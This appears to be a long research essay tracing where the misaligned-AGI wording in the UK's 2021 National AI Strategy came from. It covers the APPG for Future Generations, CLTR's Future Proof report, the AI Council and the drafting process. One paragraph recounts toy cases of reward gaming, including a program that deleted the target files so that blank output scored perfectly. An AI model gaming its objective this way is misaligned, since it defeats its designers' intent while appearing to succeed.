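- In November 2020, the month the paper came out, Cabinet Office staff sent an email with a private commitment to a "National Risk Assessment methodology review".
- In February 2021 the group launched the paper online. Nine MPs, one of them a minister attending in a private capacity, and 14 peers came, along with two senior civil servants who worked on risk and seven other officials and parliamentary staff.
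- In March the Integrated Review contained the public promise.
- The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton, saying that his work had contributed to the Review.

Someone had also "apparently" sent the paper to John Bew, who led the Review.

This is much better evidence than anything the group has offered on AI. The group had made a specific request, the responsible office had responded in writing before ministers made their promise, and a senior official later gave it some credit. But the email came three months before the launch, so the people who attended it cannot have prompted the email. Brian and Hilton also counted interest from the Lords risk committee in the paper's favour, but that committee existed partly because the group had asked for it, and Rees was a member. Officials write polite letters to many contributors to a review, and "contributed" could describe almost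 any level of involvement.

Brian and Hilton also gave inconsistent figures for attendance at the launch. They itemised 23 parliamentarians and nine staff, 32 people in total, but elsewhere in the report they wrote of "over 32 cross-party Parliamentarians and senior civil servants". Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, also gives a higher figure, 32 parliamentarians plus civil servants.

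### What 85 percent and 67 percent meant

Brian and Hilton estimated their part in the commitment at 85 percent for attribution and 67 percent for counterfactual impact. Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), later defined both measures in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*.

Attribution is the group's share of the useful work done by outside organisations, so the shares of all those organisations add up to 100 percent. It excludes work done by civil servants. If officials had already decided on a review and only one outside group had pressed for it, that group could claim 100 percent attribution for a change it did not cause.

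Counterfactual impact is the chance that a change would not have happened without a particular group. Estimates for different groups can add up to more than 100 percent. For example, if ten organisations each took an essential step, each could claim 100 percent. An estimate of 67 percent leaves about a one in three chance that the government would have made the promise anyway.

The staff arrived at the one-in-three estimate after reconsidering. Before they wrote the paper, they would have put the chance of the government reviewing its methods anyway at below 10 percent. Then it agreed so easily that they suspected they had been "suggesting things in line with internal government plans". The suspicion was reasonable because Hilton and Baylon had interviewed people from the departments that dealt with these risks, and some of the complaints in the paper may have been the officials' own. The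 pandemic had also just shown that the old methods had failed, so the government may have been ready to review them without the paper.

In 2025 Hilton lowered the attribution to 50 percent, in a combined score for the promise and the Lords committee. Others, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had done much of the work to get the government to follow through. He left the counterfactual figure at 67 percent and lowered his rating of the promise's importance from high to medium. He made an even bigger cut to the group's other major claim from 2021, a Scottish plan for a law to protect future generations, lowering attribution from 95 percent to 45. Some of the reduction reflects other organisations' work since 2021, not exaggeration in the original estimates. Still, these are people's estimates of their own impact, and although they were unusually careful, they roughly halved the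 credit they gave themselves when they reassessed it.

### Why the group did not claim the AI strategy

Brian and Hilton published their report in October 2021, within weeks of the AI strategy, but did not mention the strategy. Although their figures stop in June, they covered later events in a section on policy changes that they had not directly caused but might have contributed to.

Two of the entries there are from September 2021. One is a United Nations report with several commitments to future generations. They called their own role in it "negligible" because they thought it would have happened without them. The other is Mordaunt's call for evidence on national resilience. They noticed that she had mentioned CSER and FHI, but they had no evidence that their work was the cause and remained sceptical.

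The AI strategy would have fitted easily into this section. The authors listed a development in which they had played almost no part, and they were writing partly for funders who cared about existential risk, whom they told that each £35,000 bought roughly one major policy success. Those funders would have wanted to hear about a government statement on misaligned AGI. Discretion doesn't explain the omission very well either, because the authors had disclosed a private commitment from the Cabinet Office. If the secretariat had known of any contribution to the AGI wording, it would very probably have said so.

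The omission may have more innocent explanations. Hilton's later list of the group's documents dates the report to July 2021, so the staff had probably written most of it by then and added a few items afterwards. They may have missed the AGI commitment, which is on page 60 of a long plan about growth and skills. A member could also have raised AGI with a minister without telling the staff. The report was about the work of one secretariat, so there was no reason for it to include what CSER or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had achieved on AI. The omission is therefore evidence against the group being a direct source of the wording, but much weaker evidence against the wider network being one. A commenter from CSER wrote beneath the report that the groups together had probably played "a significant role" in the government's engagement with extreme risks, but did not mention the AI strategy.

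Hilton's 2025 review again left the AI strategy out of the group's successes. This omission is harder to dismiss as an oversight, because he was writing four years after the strategy. He described his own interests while he ran the group as long-term decision-making in government, national risk management and pandemic preparedness. He noted that the government now funded research on AI safety and was behaving as though the risk were real, but he claimed no credit for this. He also thought that more work on specific risks might have achieved more.

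### After 2021

Money was short even in the group's most successful period. Hilton failed to raise enough to expand the group, and he cut his work to one day a week in February 2021, seven months before the AI strategy came out. Brian resigned in March 2022 and Baylon took over, turning the group towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In early 2024 she had to stop work because of a family emergency. Nobody could replace her, and the group lost its registration that March.

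Baylon revived the group in 2025, and it registered again and resumed its events that November. Hilton had left for good by then. The group had still not published its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had questioned former heads of the civil service.

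## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Future Proof report

Sam Hilton, who coordinated the parliamentary group, was one of the eleven contributors to *Future Proof*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published on 2 June 2021. Brian and Hilton record that the group's staff contributed work to the report and ran an event to launch it. It was probably better placed to affect the AI strategy than anything else the campaigners wrote that year, because it came out while the government was still preparing the strategy and Ord and colleagues gave costs for ten of their nineteen proposals.

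### The founders and the Alpenglow name

Both of CLTR's founders had worked in government. Angus Mercer trained as a lawyer and became head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, where he also wrote speeches and advised on policy in the Secretary of State's office. Before that, according to CSER, he helped to run a London public affairs consultancy whose clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office, according to CSER's page *Sophie Dannreuther*. She co-founded HIPE, a grassroots organisation that helps civil servants get the most impact from their careers, while in government.

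The think tank's company appears to be Alpenglow Group Limited. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, an entry in a database of British companies, lists 11 November 2019 as the date of incorporation and Dannreuther as a director until the end of 2024. The entry does not mention CLTR, but two people who joined the board in November 2024 had close ties to CLTR. Gabriella Overödder was its first operations manager, and Piers Millett had contributed to *Future Proof*. The company still had the Alpenglow name in 2025, after the founders had begun publishing as CLTR.

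They therefore started work shortly before the pandemic. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says on its *About* page that policymakers were constantly dealing with immediate political problems and neglecting long-term ones. It offered government "extra hands" for the long-term work.

### How CLTR connected academics with officials

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge supplied most of the expertise in *Future Proof*, and its lead authors were Mercer, Dannreuther and Ord. The format would have been familiar to a civil servant. The report briefly explained why each main recommendation mattered, and for many it gave an annual cost and suggested which part of government should be responsible. *Future Proof* asked for action within twelve months and timed its costings for the Comprehensive Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. It also invited officials to meet the experts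 or book a policy workshop.

An official who wanted a line on AI risk in a draft could get a ready-made option this way, and an introduction to the person who thought of it. This is a sensible way to influence policy, but it leaves little evidence because officials rarely credit the briefings they use.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, held talks with UK policymakers some years before CLTR did and generated hundreds of policy options. It concluded that some were premature because academics did not yet agree on the nature of the problems or what to do about them. It had more success with a report on unprecedented technological risks, which it said senior civil servants, advisers and politicians had read. The Government Chief Scientist's office also invited it to contribute a chapter on existential risk to an annual report. Some people in Whitehall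 therefore knew the general argument before CLTR existed, which makes it harder to credit CLTR with introducing it there.

### The argument from Covid-19

Ord and colleagues began by comparing 2021 with 1945, when Britain came out of a war and built the National Health Service and national insurance. They argued that Covid had created a similar opportunity for reform. They expected public willingness to prepare for disasters to fade, as immunity fades after an infection, so they said the government should set up lasting protections while people still remembered the pandemic.

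They also warned against preparing only for another Covid. British planners had concentrated on influenza and had not planned for a lockdown. In its latest National Risk Register, a public list of threats, the government had estimated that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. The next disaster might come from an engineered virus or from AI. Any one such disaster was unlikely in a given year, but the chance that people alive in 2021, or their children and grandchildren, would face one was "uncomfortably high".

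Future Proof compared spending in the tens of millions with a pandemic that had cost more than £300 billion in 2020. The £300 billion is the rise in the official forecast of the government's deficit, from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion that November, so it leaves out the deaths and most of the private losses. The science writer Tom Chivers (2021), in the online magazine UnHerd, put the cost of all the proposals at under £50 million a year, a six-thousandth of the cost of Covid. On those numbers the plan would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another £300 billion disaster by one in 6,000. That is a small reduction, but neither Chivers nor Future Proof could show that the proposals would achieve it.

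The argument is good for preparedness in general but much weaker for AGI. Epidemics have a long history, whereas nobody has seen a misaligned human-level AI, so Covid is little evidence of how likely one is. Britain had also recognised the danger of a pandemic well before 2020. Hilton and Baylon noted, in research that Ord annexed to his evidence to the Lords risk committee, that pandemic influenza had topped British lists of concerns since the 2009 swine flu outbreak. An international index rated the UK among the best-prepared countries as recently as 2019, but the UK's planning failed. A government can officially name a risk for a decade and still be unready for it, which is a reason for caution about how much the AGI sentence achieved.

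### Rating the government's attention

Ord and colleagues gave each policy area a traffic-light colour. Green meant that government already gave a risk extensive attention compared with other risks, amber meant some but limited attention, and red meant almost complete neglect. The colours did not measure how dangerous a risk was. Biosecurity got the worst rating, between amber and red, even though the country was more than a year into a pandemic. Artificial intelligence and risk management were amber. Funding for research on extreme risks was between green and amber, because British universities were already strong in the relevant subjects.

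*Future Proof* was published without a scoring method, so its scores are expert judgements. On AI, it praised the government for setting up the Office for AI, the AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body. It also welcomed GCHQ's paper on AI ethics, which the government later cited in the National AI Strategy. It complained that policymakers often discussed bias, transparency and accountability but spent very little on understanding the full range of risks that worried AI safety researchers. It found the Integrated Review "surprisingly light on AI", though the review did promise an AI strategy.

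### The chapter on AI

Three people contributed the AI chapter. Jess Whittlestone was a senior research fellow at CSER, Markus Anderljung worked at FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung advised the AI company OpenAI on governance and policy.

*Future Proof* divided the dangers of existing AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as faking realistic videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They can do more harm as people put AI into vehicles and energy networks. Structural risks come from the way widespread use of AI changes society, even if every system works as designed. Examples are rapid mass unemployment, the entrenchment of past discrimination, and a few companies or states gaining a great deal of power.

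Future Proof devotes one paragraph to human-level AI. It warns about misaligned systems and also says that the contributors expect the technology to be highly beneficial in countless ways and see no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

They also cited a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for when AI would reach general human-level intelligence was 2040. They gave no source and did not say whether respondents thought this was certain by then or only as likely as not. Chivers cited surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which the median respondent gave an even chance by 2050, so 2040 was early by the standards of the time. Expected dates have since become much earlier, and by late 2026 senior figures at leading AI companies expected such systems within a few years.

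Chivers doubted the older surveys because only about a third of those asked had replied. The same researchers had put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at about one in six. Chivers argued that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the chance of catastrophe within his children's lifetimes would still be more than 1 percent, which would be worth worrying about. That is a fair answer if the surveys were just too pessimistic, but it doesn't help much if the respondents had no real basis for an estimate.

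The contributors made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Annual cost | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | Measure AI's capabilities and effects through a new or expanded public body, and fund research on forecasting |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | Copy TechCongress, an American placement scheme for technologists; create specialist posts; train civil servants |
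| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | None given | Make a credible public commitment and persuade other countries to do the same |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 | Employ friendly hackers and include attacks on AI systems in military exercises |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None given | Adopt a definition like those of other governments |

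The proposal on nuclear weapons was the most specific. Past false alarms had shown how easily a launch could happen by mistake, and the contributors thought automation would add to the danger without enough benefit to justify it. They also wanted Britain to promise not to run cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even to gather intelligence. On autonomous weapons, they objected that the ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do this, so the definition excluded every system diplomats were trying to discuss.

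None of the five recommendations would directly prevent a misaligned AGI. Better monitoring might give the government earlier warning of one, and more experts would help it understand the warning. The other three would be worth considering even if AGI never came. This probably made the chapter easier to accept, because officials did not have to believe in AGI to agree with the recommendations. The contributors presented AGI as a reason for action and asked for practical measures, not for ministers to say publicly that they took AGI seriously.

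### £35 million for computing power

The most expensive request was for a pool of computing power costing about £35 million a year, which appeared in a separate chapter on research to which Haydn Belfield of CSER contributed. Ord had proposed the pool earlier in the year without estimating its cost.

Recent advances in machine learning had needed more computing power than universities and charities could afford, and Ord and colleagues argued that this had skewed research towards short-term aims. Ord had told the Lords committee that leading academics were moving to companies, which left fewer people to train the next generation of PhD students. He also wanted the fund to buy from data centres in Britain to benefit the domestic industry, so supporters could present the idea as economic policy. The United States was already looking into a similar scheme.

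The £35 million was about fifteen times the combined cost of the priced recommendations in the AI chapter, and roughly two-thirds of the cost of the whole plan. The annual figures in *Future Proof* add up to about £53 million, slightly more than Chivers reported. Some of that may be double counting, because the £8.3 million for reforming risk management matches the total in Ord's earlier proposal, which already included £2.19 million for AI experts and monitoring.

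Belfield's chapter also dealt with misalignment most directly, recommending more public money for four kinds of safety research but giving no sum:

- Alignment research looks for ways to train a system to learn what its makers want, even when they cannot write it down exactly.
- Robustness research tries to make a system behave well in situations unlike those in its training, including ones that an attacker has designed.
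- Interpretability research examines the inner workings of a trained model to see why it behaves as it does.
- Assurance research looks for ways to show that a system is reliable enough for high-stakes uses, where traditional testing does not work on modern AI.

### Endorsements, press and a minister

Seven public figures endorsed *Future Proof*. They included Pauline Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's joint committee on national security; Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister; and Andrew Weber, who had run American programmes against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Three others, Rees, Browne and Hobhouse, belonged to the network that had produced the report. None of the seven was a serving minister. Their endorsements supported resilience without mentioning AI, so they don't show whether the seven agreed with the report about AGI.

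The Axios article *The world needs a chief risk officer* recommended that leaders around the world read *Future Proof*, and focused on its proposal for a senior official with the power to examine government policy for serious dangers.

Chivers gave more space to misaligned AI. He described experiments in which programs had met their designers' goals in unwanted ways. In one, researchers told simulated creatures to travel between two points as fast as possible, expecting them to develop clever limbs. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over in the right direction. Another set of programs had to produce text files that matched some originals. One deleted the originals, after which any program could hand in a blank file for a perfect score. These were toy systems, but Chivers worried about a far more powerful one running a power grid or military equipment. He thought Future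 Proof could have gone further in recommending that government bring in expertise from places such as FHI.

Brian and Hilton listed "government interest in the 'Future Proof' report" among the signs of their group's progress, without naming a department. Penny Mordaunt spoke about resilience the following month. She reportedly named CSER and FHI, which between them employed most of *Future Proof*'s contributors, so the report may have helped bring them to her attention. But the government had promised a resilience strategy in the Integrated Review in March, before *Future Proof* came out, and CSER and FHI had been talking to officials for years. Her interest in resilience could therefore have arisen without *Future Proof*, and the connection to CLTR remains a guess.

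Mercer followed up her remarks in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) paper that quotes them, which he wrote with Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director. CLTR posted the paper in February 2022, more than four months after the AI strategy came out.

### Contact with the Office for AI

Whittlestone is the clearest link between *Future Proof* and the Office for AI. When CLTR hired her as its head of AI policy in December 2021, it wrote that she had given expert advice to several government bodies, including the Office for AI. Longterm Wiki's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* has a copy of the announcement.

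A contributor to the AI chapter therefore had a route to the officials who published the strategy. CLTR did not say when she gave the advice or what it was about, so it may have been unrelated to the strategy. She was working for Cambridge at the time and did not join CLTR until March 2022, so any influence she had in 2021 should be credited at least as much to the university centres. CLTR had good reason to make a new colleague's experience sound impressive, and it would have been natural to mention the AI strategy if she could publicly claim a part in it.

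There seems to be no public record of CLTR itself meeting the Office for AI between March 2021, when the government announced its plans for a strategy in the Integrated Review, and the launch in September. This is only weak evidence that no meeting took place, because departments publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers and the most senior officials meet, but not of those that the civil servants who write drafts meet. Mercer and Dannreuther could have talked to someone in the office many times without any public record of it. But they had limited time for any one document, because they were CLTR's only staff until December 2021 and were working on biosecurity and risk management as well as AI.

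When the strategy appeared, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh commended the government for recognising a responsibility to anticipate and manage long-term risks. They highlighted its commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring progress, safety research and computing capacity, and asked ministers to fund them in the coming Spending Review. They did not claim any part in drafting the strategy. They offered to support the government "however we can", which suggests they hoped to be consulted and had not just helped to write it, though the offer may only have been politeness.

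CLTR has publicised its influence in other cases. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a recommendation to donors from about 2023, credits it with contributing to the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and with helping to extend the period that the National Security Risk Assessment covers from two years to five. The 2021 National AI Strategy is not among its examples. Founders Pledge did not present the list as complete, but a government commitment on misaligned AGI would have been an obvious example for donors concerned about extreme risks. Its absence suggests that CLTR either had little to do with the wording or could not prove a connection.

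### Overlapping people and money

Ten of the eleven contributors to *Future Proof* had a post or affiliation at CSER or FHI. The exception was Leung, who sat on CLTR's board with another contributor, the FHI biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. The report had ties to the parliamentary group through Hilton and Tildy Stokes, a founder of the group whom the authors thanked for her help. They also thanked Beard and Avin, the CSER researchers who had given evidence to the Lords risk committee. Five of the six publications they recommended for further reading came from CSER or FHI, and the sixth from an American commission on AI and national security.

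Because of this overlap, support from one of these organisations adds little to support from another. Ord's proposal for risk management, for example, appeared as an FHI working paper, as evidence to the Lords, and as part of *Future Proof*. Small fields often have this kind of overlap, because few people know the subject and they tend to work together.

The parliamentary group and CLTR also had overlapping sources of funding. By June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's entry on the group. Founders Pledge recommended both organisations to its donors. CLTR says it was influenced by effective altruism, mainly by the idea of choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also lists social justice, private sector risk management and the academic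 study of existential risk as influences.

In his submission to the Lords, Ord wrote that experts and philanthropists had offered to explore part-funding the government bodies he was proposing. He estimated that about £5 million might be available from three potential sources. About twenty people had expressed an interest in leading or working in the new bodies.

### Criticism of the network's access

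The sharpest criticism came in 2023, two years after the AI strategy, when the British campaign group The Citizens published *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1*. The report attacked the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit preparing for an international summit on AI safety. The Citizens argued that the taskforce had too many ties to large technology companies and to effective altruism, and that these ties explained why the summit would discuss a distant apocalypse and give less attention to present harms. They also asked why the government had not chosen researchers with a different outlook.

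One of their examples was David Krueger, an AI researcher on the taskforce. The Citizens listed grants to him of $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, the two funds that had paid for the parliamentary group.

The Citizens showed that the same few donors had supported several people with access to government, but not that the money changed anyone's advice. Somebody who already believed that AI was dangerous would naturally apply to a fund that shared the belief, and the government might have wanted the same experts even if no donor had supported them. The Citizens themselves described the credentials of another member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as "unparalleled". They did not discuss CLTR or the 2021 strategy.

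Still, the general complaint applies to some of what happened in 2021. Under Ord's proposal, officials would have relied on one small group that had assessed the risk, designed the institutions to deal with it, suggested who might run them and found donors who might help to pay. This would be a concern even if everyone involved was sincere. People who thought AGI unlikely, or who cared more about discriminatory software, had no comparable offer to make. However, the arrangement was not secret, since Ord described it in a signed submission that Parliament published, and the government didn't take it up.

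CLTR's description of its work could serve as an answer to such criticism, though it was not written as a reply to The Citizens. CLTR says that it is independent and non-partisan, gives government "genuinely impartial thinking", and aims to work with a broad coalition. Its own assurance cannot settle whether it is impartial. Founders Pledge makes a better case, arguing that governments often lack the expertise to deal with AI and biological risks, so outsiders have to provide it. Chivers similarly thought that Whitehall was making too little use of a rare British strength. These arguments justify consulting the specialists, but they don't explain why so few outsiders should check their advice.

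Some evidence also suggests that the donors did not control the work closely. In a 2025 retrospective on the parliamentary group, Sam Hilton wrote that its topics changed a great deal when Baylon took over from him. He thought funders connected with effective altruism might for a time have been paying for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he could have warned them more clearly. His example is from after 2021 and concerns a different organisation, but it suggests that the staff of these small groups had a lot of freedom.

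A milder objection is that AGI takes up too much of the debate. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how automated systems affect society, accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks deserve serious thought. But it objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive while highly capable existing models already need urgent regulation. This criticism fits *Future Proof* poorly, because the report's AI chapter gives one paragraph to misaligned human-level AI and much more space to problems with present systems, including discrimination and the concentration of power.

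The network was also much smaller in 2021 than when The Citizens attacked it. By November 2024 CLTR had fifteen employees and £3.84 million in the bank, according to Endole. In summer 2021, when officials were finishing the AI strategy, it had only Mercer and Dannreuther.

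## How the strategy was drafted, and where else the wording could have come from

Officials in the Office for AI wrote the strategy. The campaigning groups could have influenced them, but the officials could also draw on the office's own expert committee, comments from other departments and several years of earlier AI policy.

### What the government had said about AGI before 2021

British AI policy began as industrial policy. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the sector for ministers in *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK*. Hall recalls in *Embedding AI everywhere and at every level* that the review's top recommendation was data trusts, which are legal arrangements for sharing data with confidence. The AI Sector Deal followed in April 2018, with nearly £1 billion from government, companies and universities.

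Ministers set up the AI Council under the deal, and also created the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. According to the UK government in 2021, the council brought together industry, academia and the public sector, the office ran overall AI policy, and the centre worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI. None of these descriptions includes long-term danger, so Action 9 of the strategy, which had the Office for AI coordinate assessments of long-term risk, seems to have given the office a new task.

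Parliament had heard more about AGI than ministers had said about it. The Lords committee on AI, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, took evidence from Bostrom and both groups of university researchers and reported in April 2018. The last of its five proposed principles for an AI code was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". That principle would forbid a simple autonomous weapon, which has nothing to do with AGI, but it would not help much with a misaligned system, which might acquire such a power without anyone granting it. In its reply, the government agreed with the committee that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors and that a general AI law would be inappropriate.

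Officials quoted that exchange when they reopened the question of regulation in 2021, but they quoted no earlier government position on AGI and relied instead on Russell, Dafoe and the GCHQ paper. Civil servants usually restate an agreed position when they have one, so the government had probably never adopted one on AGI. The subject may still have come up in passing in a speech or a reply to a committee. In September 2019, for example, Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". In 2021 the government put the concern in a formal policy document for the first time and attached two actions to it.

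### The AI Council's Roadmap

According to Hall, a member of the AI Council, the government asked the council in 2020 to produce a plan for the next five years. The council published its *AI Roadmap* in January 2021. Its twenty members came from companies such as Microsoft, Mastercard and Ocado, and from universities and public bodies. The Office for AI, which later wrote the strategy, was the council's secretariat, so it had worked closely with the people who called for a strategy.

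The UK AI Council said the Roadmap was "not a draft strategy". The Roadmap grouped its recommendations under research; skills; data and public trust; and the adoption of AI across the economy. Neither the recommendations nor the discussion around them mentioned AGI, misaligned AI, or existential or catastrophic risk.

Two passages come close. In one, the council urged the government to plan "for the next 10-50 years", long enough for AGI to arrive by many experts' estimates, but the sentence is about keeping up with the science and its ethical, security and social effects. In the other, the council suggested a "moonshot", an ambitious research programme with a single goal, to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". Its stated reason was that such methods would speed up the use of AI in many sectors, so safety here means what makes customers and the public willing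 to adopt a product. The money could also have funded research on misalignment, but the council did not argue for it on those grounds.

The council's section on security presents AI mainly as a tool for detecting cyberattacks and making sense of large amounts of conflicting intelligence. The council also warned that people without a basic understanding of AI would be vulnerable to "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear". Officials, by contrast, proposed considering AI itself as a top-level security issue.

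The Roadmap has one parallel with the strategy's AGI passages. Its introduction and "The longer term" both begin with AI's cycles of boom and bust and the "AI winters" that followed. The council concluded that "this time things are different", while officials treated the history as a reason for doubt and then said that the government should take AGI seriously anyway. The officials had certainly read the Roadmap, but the story of the AI winters is often told, and they used it to introduce a point that the council had not made.

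Much of the rest of the strategy follows earlier advice. A University of Birmingham commentary called the strategy "reassuringly familiar" after the ambitious reports that preceded it. The AGI passages stand out because the government's main advisers on the strategy had not asked for them in print.

### From the announcement to the draft

The government committed to a national AI strategy in March 2021, the month it published the Integrated Review. Officials later summarised the Review's aim for AI as finding "new paths for UK excellence in AI" that would bring prosperity and security and help to shape the international order. They also said it set out how technical standards could make new technologies more transparent and accountable. These aims are economic and diplomatic, and they give a drafter little help in writing about misaligned AGI.

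The AI Council then ran a survey with The Alan Turing Institute. *AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey* (2021), a notice from the technology trade association techUK, invited replies by 20 June from anyone who researched, developed, worked with or used AI. Staff at the Cambridge and Oxford centres could have replied, and so could people who thought their concerns were exaggerated.

The organisers grouped the survey questions under the Roadmap's four themes, according to the Alan Turing Institute and AI Council's *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report* (2021). Long-term safety was not one of the themes, and the closest was data, infrastructure and public trust. More than 400 people responded. Officials used the results in the strategy's passages on skills and government purchasing. For example, 81 percent of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping the best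 AI staff, and 72 percent wanted the government to make buyers more confident about AI.

Marc Warner, a member of the council who ran the AI company Faculty, discussed more of the results in the company's article *The UK has the chance to be a world leader* (2021) on 10 September. He reported that 88 percent of respondents thought Britain should seek to lead on data governance and that more than three-quarters saw more regulation as a priority for public trust. None of the findings that he or the officials quoted concerns AGI. A respondent may have raised it in a comment, but the survey's design gave respondents little reason to do so.

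There is almost no public record of the drafting between the survey and the launch. Hall wrote that the Office for AI, "working with us and others", produced "what was adopted as the National AI Strategy", but she did not name the others. Officials thanked people across the country who had shared their views but, unlike the council in its Roadmap, did not name them. Civil servants do not sign policy documents. The published account therefore does not identify who wrote the AGI sentence or who, if anyone, suggested it to them.

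### Clearance and a new digital secretary

Ministers normally need the agreement of colleagues in other departments before they present a Command Paper to Parliament. They usually get it through an exchange of letters, known in Whitehall as a write-round, after officials have shared drafts. The letters typically stay closed to the public for about twenty years.

Many parts of government had reason to read the draft closely because the strategy gave them work. The Ministry of Defence had to publish its own AI strategy, the Department for Education had to run training courses, and the Intellectual Property Office had to hold a consultation. Action 10 named national security bodies and the armed forces as partners in understanding catastrophic risks. Those bodies must at least have accepted the sentence, and they may have changed it. An earlier draft could have contained a firmer version, but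 there is no public copy.

Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) judged in *Innovation and opportunity* that the strategy could be read primarily as a "signalling" document. If so, a department with no interest in AGI would have had little reason to object to a sentence about it, and the sentence's clearance would show only that nobody minded enough to remove it.

Nadine Dorries replaced Oliver Dowden as digital secretary on 15 September, a week before publication. Warner had written on 10 September that he expected the full launch at London Tech Week later that month, so the date was set while Dowden was still in charge. Officials could have added Dorries's foreword in a few days, but she is unlikely to have also revised page 60. In a written statement to the Commons, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Dorries (2021) promised that the Office for AI would publish a plan to monitor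 progress.

If a minister took a personal interest in the AGI wording, Dowden and Kwasi Kwarteng are better candidates than Dorries. Kwarteng became business secretary in January 2021 and held the post throughout the drafting. There is no public sign that either took such an interest, and ministers do not usually write the detailed passages of a strategy themselves.

### Other people who could have supplied the wording

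Stuart Russell has the best-documented link to the text of anyone outside government. Two of the three footnotes to the first AGI passage lead to his work. He was also one of about thirty people whom the AI Council thanked by name for contributing to its work, including their views on the Roadmap. More than 450 people had answered its call for volunteers in October 2019.

The council's silence on AGI makes it less likely that Russell persuaded its members. But officials could have used his book *Human Compatible* without speaking to him. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, so his name would have reassured a sceptical reader more than a philosopher's. Russell had some connection to the campaigners, since his university was a partner of the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. Still, an official could have taken the idea from his book without help from a British think tank.

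Individual members of the AI Council could have raised AGI in their quarterly meetings or in private, even though they left it out of the Roadmap. Warner is the most plausible candidate. In a September 2021 article he called for "clear, practical AI safety technology", though he meant software that was unbiased, private and reliable as well as safe. He also compared AI to steel, which goes into both cars and guns, and argued that government should regulate its uses. The analogy fits AGI poorly, because the worry there is about the system itself. In 2023 he told the BBC that governments might eventually have to ban powerful AGI systems. He may already have held strong views on AGI in 2021, but his article does not show it.

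The council also thanked Lord Clement-Jones, who had joined the Lords committee on risk planning partly because of Martin Rees's writing. He had chaired the Lords inquiry into AI in 2018 and co-chaired the parliamentary group on AI, so officials at the Office for AI would have known him. There is no evidence that he suggested a line on AGI, but if he did, the Cambridge centre would deserve some of the credit through Rees.

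The UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) names Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as "the Advisor to the Office for AI". The council thanked him and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, for their contributions, and the strategy includes a box on the company's protein-folding system, AlphaFold. DeepMind's founders had set it up to build general AI, so it had an obvious interest in persuading the government that AGI was a serious prospect. Some of its researchers also worked on AGI safety.

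An adviser to the office that drafted the strategy could easily have proposed a sentence on AGI. However, only the title of Hassabis's role is public, and advising on the AI industry would be enough to explain it. The strategy also puts the danger before the benefits. A company that hoped to build AGI might have preferred a passage that gave the two equal weight, but this one placed no duty on developers, so the company had no reason to fear it.

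The section that contains the sentence shows clearer signs of influence from the security side of government. After the opening sentence on AGI, most of page 60 deals with the ordinary concerns of security officials, who may well have written or edited those lines. Their usual work is to stop hostile people, whereas with misaligned AGI the system itself would be the threat. They are a likely source for the phrase "top-level security issue" but a less likely one for "non-aligned".

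The Cabinet Office is a more interesting possible source. The strategy's list of related policies links the words "National Resilience Strategy" to the page for the July 2021 consultation, in which Penny Mordaunt wrote of the need to follow the work of organisations like FHI. Somebody involved in the AI strategy therefore knew of the page before the text was final. The link does not show that the drafters read the consultation paper or agreed with it, and the Cabinet Office could have supplied the entry itself while checking the draft. But it is the only place where the strategy directs readers to an official document that discussed the Oxford and Cambridge centres.

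The influence of advisers in Downing Street is the hardest to assess. Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser and an enthusiast for new technology, left in November 2020, four months before the government announced the strategy. Johnson's United Nations speech suggests that somebody on his staff knew Ord's book. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, also became National Technology Adviser in June 2021, and Ord had advised the Government Office for Science, which Vallance led. None of this shows that any of them worked on the AGI passages.

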